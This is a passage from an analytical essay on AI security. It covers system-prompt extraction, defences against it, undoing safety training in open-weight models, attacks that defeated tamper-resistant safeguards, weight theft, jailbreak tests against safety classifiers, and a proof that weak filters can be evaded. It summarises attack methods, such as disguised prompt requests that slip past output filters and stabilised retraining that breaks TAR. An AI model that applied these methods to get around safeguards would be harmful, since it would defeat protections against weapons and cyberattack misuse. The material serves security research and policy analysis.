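Even these scores can overstate how much of a prompt an attacker has recovered. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also measures how many of a prompt's key terms, such as the names of its tools and rules, an attacker recovers. One older method recovered 0.3% of the key terms but still scored 41% for similarity of meaning. The paper's new method recovered 31% on average across 150 prompts given to GPT-4o, and between 4% and 77% from six agents that operate phones, websites or computers.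 Extraction became harder as prompts grew longer, and when users saw only part of the model's output. So an attacker can usually get the gist of a long prompt, but may not get all of it.

### Instructions, filters and unreadable prompts

The simplest defence is a line telling the model not to reveal its system prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models with prompts they had written themselves. The line lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the original prompt from 0.719 to 0.676, a reduction of 6%. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the line than without it. A longer instruction that described the known extraction techniques reduced similarity by 18%, to 0.587.

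Li and colleagues saw a larger effect. With a similar line, their method recovered 15% of key terms, down from 50%, although similarity of meaning fell only from 81% to 73%. They did not try an adaptive attack against this defence.

A company can instead filter the output. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the model repeated five consecutive tokens of its prompt. Their original attack then failed completely against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one of the open models. They adapted it by asking for the prompt in a disguised form that they could convert back. The filter still blocked almost everything on Alpaca-7B, because the model was too weak to follow the request. The larger Vicuna-33B leaked 35% of its prompts despite the filter, and Llama-2-chat-70B leaked 72%. This kind of filter therefore becomes less effective as models get better at following instructions.

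Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, accept that the prompt will leak and try to make the leaked text useless. They start with a random prompt and a set of sample questions. Software repeatedly changes the random prompt to bring the model's answers closer to those it gives with the original prompt. The result should look like nonsense but have the same effect as the original.

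In the "hard" version of this method, the new prompt consists of ordinary tokens. The "soft" version works on the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Suppose each token had a single number, with "formal" at 2 and "brief" at 3. A soft prompt could use 2.4, which the model can process even though it matches no word. Real models represent each token with a long list of numbers, so a soft prompt can use far more values that match no word.

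Pape and colleagues compared answers under the original and obfuscated prompts on eight measures and found the obfuscated version about as good. They then tried three attacks to recover the original prompt. The attack that used only queries failed, as did one of the two that used the model's weights. The other weight-based attack recovered single words but no meaningful text, and it also required the soft prompt.

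This is the strongest of the three defences on paper, but the evidence comes only from attacks its inventors ran. The soft version also needs access to the model's inner layers, which a business renting a model through an API usually lacks. Matching answers to sample questions may not preserve a safety rule that matters only in rare cases, and staff can't check for the rule by reading the prompt. The method suits a business that wants to hide the wording of its instructions, but it does much less to hide the rules themselves, since users can watch the model follow them.

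### Treating the prompt as public

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*). Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the system and watching what it does, even if they never see the wording.

In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt states a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer may be able to talk the model into a larger transfer, even without having read the prompt. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who knows it still can't exceed it. OWASP recommends enforcing all critical controls outside the model and keeping passwords and other credentials out of the prompt.

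Anthropic takes a similar view. In a July 2026 post that also listed what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, Anthropic wrote that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, that it does not intend to prevent this, and that it publishes the prompts itself.

Few of Anthropic's competitors publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Willison (2026) described Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products, but xAI still had a public collection of Grok prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub later that year.

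Neither company publishes everything. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats. Willison also found that Claude had rules for ending abusive conversations that were not in the published text. When he asked about them, Claude answered that they came from one of several extra blocks added for particular features.

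xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two incidents involving unauthorised changes to them. In July 2025 it blamed a later episode, in which Grok produced antisemitic posts, partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison could not find that line in the published history. A published prompt is therefore useful to users, but they can't assume that it is the one running.

Companies may also have to show prompts to regulators without publishing them. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement, and Meta declined to sign.

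### Does knowing the rules help an attacker?

Hiding a system prompt plausibly offers some protection. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets a model discuss a sensitive topic in detail if the setting appears educational. An attacker who reads that rule knows what setting to invent without trial and error. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether reading the rule makes attacks more successful.

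Li and colleagues tested an attack with and without the extracted system prompt. They tried to make GPT-4o abandon its task and print a harmless sentence of their choosing. The attack succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt, and much more often when they included text that different extraction methods had recovered.

| Extraction method | Key terms recovered | Success of the later attack |
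|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% |
| O2P | 0.3% | 41% |
| PRSA | 5% | 53% |
| T-GPS | 10% | 71% |
| Naive | 17% | 54% |
| RTS | 20% | 67% |
| ExtraHerO (their own) | 31% | 77% |

The second row makes it doubtful that knowledge of the prompt alone explains the higher success rates. O2P recovered almost none of the key terms, yet the success rate tripled. Li and colleagues also worded the attack differently when they included the extracted text, so the new wording may account for much of the increase. The further rise from 41% to 77% fits the idea that better knowledge of the prompt helps, but the pattern is inconsistent, because T-GPS had a higher success rate than two methods that recovered more key terms.

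A fairer comparison would keep the wording the same and supply the real prompt, a false prompt of the same length, or no prompt. It would also measure whether an attacker can get dangerous help, such as help with a weapon, which neither Li and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured. Making a chatbot print a harmless sentence shows that an attacker can override its task, but not that the attacker can get dangerous help, which the model's training and separate classifiers also guard against.

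Even if knowing the prompt helps attackers, hiding it adds little protection by the cost test. Zhang and colleagues paid less than $1 to recover a prompt from GPT-4, so secrecy added at most that much to F, the one-time cost of an attack. Longer prompts and better defences will raise that cost, but only for the first person to extract the text. Li and colleagues took some of their test prompts from public collections of leaked prompts, which anyone can read for free.

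## How long do closed weights protect the safeguards inside a model?

Someone who obtains a model's weights can undo its safety training and run it without the company's safety classifiers or monitoring, all of which still stand in the way of someone who has only extracted the system prompt. Keeping the weights private therefore protects much more than keeping the prompt private, but only until somebody steals them or releases another model that can do the same things.

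### What a copy of the weights changes

People who run their own copy of a model escape the company's logging and limits, and they can leave out the input and output classifiers. Nobody can recall the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Anthropic could withdraw and repair Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because it had never released the weights.

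The main safeguard inside the weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and further training can reverse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested open models with extra safeguards against retraining. Simple, well-known attacks without retraining raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

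By the cost test, that $200 is a fixed cost, F, that only one person has to pay. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models altered to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested some altered models and found almost no guardrails left. Each later use costs only the computing, and the user has no account that could be banned.

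### Safeguards meant to survive release

Several teams have tried to build safeguards that withstand retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR. TAR first scrambles the numbers the model computes internally when it reads hazardous text, while trying to preserve the numbers it computes for other text. It then simulates retraining attacks and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress.

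The TAR team measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on weapons-related topics, on which guessing scores 25%. They tried 28 attacks, mostly the same kind of retraining with different settings, and reported that TAR resisted most of them. They claimed it could resist up to 5,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks on the biology version of TAR. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices made during training. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The TAR team's figures fell within the range of these results, so they were not wrong, but an attacker can keep the best run. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, for example, five independent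 runs give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%.

The model had also kept the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. When Qi and colleagues retrained it on harmless biology text, its score on the hazardous questions largely recovered. An earlier version of the TAR model scored over 45% without retraining when the questions were in its usual chat format. With a second method, RepNoise, retraining on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of the behaviour the method was meant to remove.

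Part of TAR's resistance seems to have come from exploding gradients, which Athalye and colleagues also found in defences for image classifiers. The gradients in the first few steps of retraining were so large that they probably damaged the model. Once Qi and colleagues kept those steps stable, the attack worked reliably. TAR had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach, as gradient masking makes a classifier's errors harder to find.

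Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, should resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Newer methods have not solved the problem. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

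### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this by filtering the training text. They listed terms common in papers on hazardous biology and searched every training document for them. They kept the documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the total. They then used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

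The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that did not show the answer choices together. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

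They then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods. Retraining on unrelated text, which had revived the knowledge in models protected by TAR, had no effect on the filtered models.

The protection from data filtering doesn't depend on secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models and filtering code. An attacker who reads the filter's list of terms learns which subjects are missing, but not the missing facts. Filtering therefore meets Kerckhoffs's standard much better than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the weights.

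However, an attacker can put the knowledge back. The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, because the harmless stand-in datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. But anyone who succeeded could share the retrained model.

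The filtered models could also use hazardous information if a person or a web search tool put it in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards held up when the model was both retrained and given the information in the prompt. Because filtered models can use information they are given, a company with a closed model could train a filtered model and give only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material, which it could protect with ordinary credentials.

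The evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, and some other attempts have been less successful. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for removing specialised facts than for preventing general behaviour such as writing insults, which requires no rare knowledge. It may be hard to use against cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers still have no rigorous way to estimate how dangerous a model could become after realistic tampering.

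### Theft of weights and of ideas

For a closed model, these weaknesses matter only once someone else has the weights. The US research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection for weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

Weights have some advantages as a secret. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the file is huge and almost nobody needs direct access to it, even inside the company. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a data centre's security system let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave without an explanation, a thief would need 200 days to copy the whole file over the network. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because the text they receive takes up very little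 space.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, nevertheless writes that companies are not yet doing enough to stop the most capable state attackers. People with permission to use a model can leak it too. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

Companies have more trouble protecting what they know about building models than protecting the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. These techniques are in code on laptops, in documents, in conversations and in people's heads. The report lists 44 ways to obtain them. Experts consulted for the report thought even weak attackers had a good chance of success by targeting people,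 who may give away a secret in casual conversation or a conference talk.

The report mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. But researchers work more slowly when they can't talk freely, and the two highest levels of protection might require government help. Brundage expects that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much.

A leaked technique does not remove any safeguard from the company's own model, but it can help a competitor catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a competitor who learned eight months' worth of improvements at once could train an equally good model with half the computing. Distillation also helps competitors catch up without stealing the weights.

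### A model shipped to every phone

Some companies have to put a model's weights on their customers' devices. In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that iPhone users were uploading to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a short code, which the system would compare with the codes of known images. The network was designed to give a resized or slightly edited copy the same code as the original.

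Because NeuralHash ran on the phone, Apple had to ship its weights. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had found a version already in the phone's operating system and published a way to run it on an ordinary computer. Within hours, other people used it to make an image with the same code as an unrelated photograph. Someone with many such images could try to make an innocent person's account look suspicious.

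Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check any matches. It had therefore planned for attackers who had the phone's model. Apple dropped the plan in 2022 after widespread objections over privacy, so real attackers never tested the secret hash. Ygvar could study NeuralHash unobserved, as Nohl and colleagues had studied the MIFARE chip. Encrypting a model on a phone can slow such study, but the phone must still decrypt the model to run it.

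### How soon open models catch up

Someone who wants a particular ability, and does not care which model provides it, can wait for an open-weight model that has it. Raschka (2026) measured this wait in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score matched one that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Moonshot had published the weights 29 days before, on 4 November, so in this case closed weights kept that general level of performance behind a company's controls for 64 days.

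Other 2026 estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months.

A model's cyberattack skills are more relevant to safeguards than its general score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks against company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gives Epoch AI's figure for a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

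| Estimate | Month in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 64 days at release |

The two cyber estimates came from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI also warned that open models might take longer to match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

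Built-in safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more tries got past the refusals. The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who switches to an open model may therefore pay less per use and also avoid monitoring by the company that runs the closed model.

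### A simple timeline

Closed weights keep an ability out of general reach only until someone steals the weights and spreads them, a copier releases an equally able model trained on the closed model's answers, or another developer independently releases an equally able open-weight model, whichever happens first.

Suppose an equally able open model, with the dangerous ability left in, appears L months after the closed one. Suppose also that copying the closed model takes longer than L months, so the open model always appears before a copy does. Thieves have the same chance, p, of success each month, and the stolen weights become public at the end of the month in which they succeed. Keeping the weights closed then protects the safeguards for an average of (1 − (1 − p)^L)/p months. The values of p below are invented, but a lag of six months is within the range of the cyber estimates.

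| Monthly chance of theft, p | Open model arrives after, L | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 4.7 months |
| 1% | 6 months | 5.9 months |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 1% | 12 months | 11.4 months |

Reducing the risk of theft from 10% to 1% a month adds more than a month of protection. Reducing it to 0.1% adds only about four more days, because the open model arrives at six months. With the risk at 1%, doubling that six-month lag would add five and a half months, but a company can't do that alone. If copiers needed only four months, protection would end by then however well the company guarded its weights.

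The calculation treats every theft as a public leak. A government that stole the weights might keep them secret, so it would have the ability while everyone else waited for the open model. The calculation also assumes that developers will keep releasing strong open models, which seems likely, at least in the near term. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

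### Control over a model and over an ability

People who say that closed weights provide lasting protection usually mean protection for one particular model. If the risk of theft is 1% a month, a company has about a 55% chance of getting through five years without its weights being stolen. Until they are stolen, the company keeps its controls on how people use that model, even if someone else releases an equally able one.

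People who call closed weights a temporary barrier are referring to the model's abilities. On the estimates above, others can get similar abilities without the safeguards within two to seven months. Each new closed model begins another delay, so companies can keep the newest abilities under control for as long as open models stay behind. But someone whose plan needs only a fixed level of ability has to wait only until open models reach that level.

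The delay is most useful if defenders act during it. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A software company may be able to fix many flaws in six months, but a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed.

### Does wide study of open models improve defences?

Supporters of open weights argue that restricting access to weights does less for safety than it seems to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers can also retrain some closed models through the company's own service. In one experiment, researchers used such a service to weaken a closed OpenAI model's safeguards for less than $0.20. But a company can inspect the training data customers send and close the service if they misuse it, while it has no control over retraining on someone else's computer.

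Open weights also let many more people find out how safeguards fail. Qi and colleagues could find TAR's weaknesses because its inventors had published their model and code. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for open design partly for this reason.

Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

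Swire's model suggests asking whether defenders can act on what they learn. Research on an open model can improve the next model and the safeguards of closed ones, but the open model's developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Attackers can study the same weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they may find flaws they can also exploit in similar closed models.

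Much of this research doesn't need the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues learned a good deal about filtering from models that were weaker than other open models of their size, though studying advanced reasoning may require something closer to DeepSeek R1. The research benefits are therefore a good argument for releasing many models, but a weaker one for releasing the first model with a new dangerous ability, because defenders would lose months they could have used to prepare.

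## Do secret safety classifiers hold against people who can only query them?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can run a separate safety classifier that users cannot remove. For many attackers, this classifier is now the hardest part of the system to get past. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people routinely get around models' refusal training but struggle with separate classifiers.

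### From written rules to a trained classifier

A classifier starts with a written description of what it should allow and block, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For its first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, the company used a language model to write many synthetic requests and answers based on the constitution. It then trained the classifiers to tell the permitted examples from the forbidden ones.

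Suppose a rule permits questions about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix but forbids instructions for producing the resulting gas in quantity. A language model can write hundreds of versions of each, as a worried parent, a chemistry teacher or a poisoner might phrase them. The classifier learns from these examples to score requests it has never seen. Synthetic examples are useful because few real users ask for help with weapons and the company can generate a new set whenever it changes a rule.

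Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, which it had released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead (a "fallback"). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to permit more harmless uses, such as explaining lab results, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, because the same knowledge can be used to develop drugs or weapons.

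### Public rules and private weights

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four categories. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block for now |
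| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Some of these lines depend on facts that a classifier can't determine from a request. Anthropic acknowledges that a penetration tester differs from an attacker in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and it blocks both until it can better identify trusted customers. Other lines move over time. Looking for a flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the second category, but it moves to the third once other widely available models can find the flaw too.

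Publishing the rules while hiding the classifiers is like publishing a cipher's design and keeping its key secret. Like a key, a classifier can be replaced, since a company can change its weights much more easily than those of the main model. But every blocked or allowed request shows something about where the classifier's boundary lies, whereas a wrong guess at a key rules out only that key. And although a new key is unrelated to the old one, a classifier retrained on similar examples will probably repeat many of its predecessor's mistakes, for the same reason that attacks transfer between image classifiers trained on similar pictures.

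The published list of blocked subjects probably gives attackers little help, because they could discover most of the subjects with a few dozen requests and the list doesn't show where the classifier misapplies its rules. But it lets outsiders hold Anthropic to its rules.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5 has a larger one than any earlier release. The margin catches more of the harmful requests that a classifier scores too low, and it limits what people can get with a jailbreak.

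Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), and someone finds a jailbreak that lowers any score by 0.3. The company can block everything that scores 0.5 or more, or add a margin by lowering the threshold to 0.3.

| Request | Score the classifier gives | Blocking from 0.5 | Blocking from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known bug, no jailbreak | 0.35 | Allowed | Blocked by mistake |
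| Finding a simple flaw, with the jailbreak | 0.25, down from 0.55 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Building a chain of exploits, with the jailbreak | 0.45, down from 0.75 | Allowed | Blocked |

With the lower threshold, the jailbreak still works, but only on the borderline request. The lower threshold also makes the service worse for honest users, because the programmer fixing a known bug now gets a refusal or a weaker model.

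A better classifier can reduce these false alarms. If retraining lowered the bug fix's score to 0.2 and left the other scores unchanged, the company could keep its margin without flagging the bug fix. Something similar seems to have happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, yet reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. The classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model.

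None of this depends on hiding the threshold. An attacker who knew that blocking started at 0.3 would still have to find a way to get a dangerous request to score below that.

### How long testers needed

Anthropic opened a version of its first Constitutional Classifiers to public attack for seven days and offered a reward for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats. Davies and colleagues report that four people extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, and that participants found only one fully universal jailbreak.

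In January 2026 Anthropic described a second generation of its classifiers, which also reads signals from inside the main model while it works. The company said testers had spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Before Fable 5's release, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

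UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking was taking longer. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

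That improvement covered a narrow area. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes most of the rest to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

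AISI's 2026 results for cyberattacks are less encouraging. In six hours, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

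OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's next model family as its most robust yet. According to a summary of the card by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI tested four models after their release and got a different result for the same OpenAI family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes software that combined known jailbreak techniques in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in OpenAI's family, and estimated that finding one this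 way would cost more than $14,000. It found universal jailbreaks for competitors' models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. For Grok, a jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

The two findings on GPT-5.6 are compatible. AISI's experts invented new attacks, while FAR.AI ran an automated search through known techniques after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses AISI found. FAR.AI warns that its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

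The hours also can't be compared directly, because the 3,700 hours include everyone who tried and failed, while AISI's six or seven hours are the time specialists took to succeed. The tests suggest that the best classifiers stop most amateurs and delay experts by hours or days. All of these testers worked by querying the systems, so the results reflect both the quality of the classifiers and any protection from hiding their weights. No one has published the same test with and without access to the weights, which would help separate the two effects.

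### A proof about weaker filters

There is also a theoretical reason to expect gaps. A classifier has to check every request quickly and cheaply, so companies make it much smaller than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this difference in computing power can make filtering impossible.

Their main theorem applies to any source that produces a wide variety of harmless prompts. For each such source, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Writing the harmful prompts takes about as much computing as writing the harmless ones.

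Since the filter can't tell these harmful prompts from the harmless ones, it must block both at almost the same rate. If it blocks 1% of the harmless prompts, it stops only about 1% of the harmful ones. Adding a safety margin doesn't help, because a filter that stopped half of the harmful prompts would also refuse about half of the harmless ones. Blocking everything would work, but the theorem is about useful filters, which let nearly all harmless prompts through.

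The same harmful prompts get past every filter of this kind, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the company uses. Hiding the filter's weights, rules or threshold would therefore make no difference in this case.

The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain calculations take a minimum amount of time, whatever method is used. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model and cannot use the model's weights or inner workings. Ball and colleagues argue that the difference in computing power is realistic. A company that trusted a filter as powerful as the model could use that filter in place of the model, and a company that didn't trust it would need a second filter to check the first.

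Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering every filter-based system, but the theorem proves only that some models can't be protected with filters. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and mention a weakness in Ethereum contracts that let thieves steal more than $60 million in 2016. They don't show that Claude or GPT-5.6 is such a model, or how many hours an attacker would need to find a gap in a real system. Quanta Magazine reports that a few months after their paper, Berkeley researchers inspired by it exploited the difference in computing power to get past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

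Filters on a model's answers can fail too. Ball and colleagues prove that in some cases even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognise harmful answers. But this applies where harm is hard to judge at all, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Instructions for making a known poison are much easier to recognise, and an output classifier can check for them however the user worded the request.

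The theorem also doesn't cover filters that use the model's internals. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers partly do this, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though they may still have gaps. An outside company that filters a model through an API can't use this kind of filter.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier it had judged no existing safeguards good enough for a model with such abilities, and had given access to only a handful of organisations. Classifiers made the public release possible. A second version of the same model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems.

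Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, which said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5 when the classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and that users would be told. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

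On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

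The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards using only prompts. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated this as a plain failure of guardrails meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

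Anthropic believed the bypass exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had unlocked only requests within its safety margin, the routine defensive work it blocks as a precaution.

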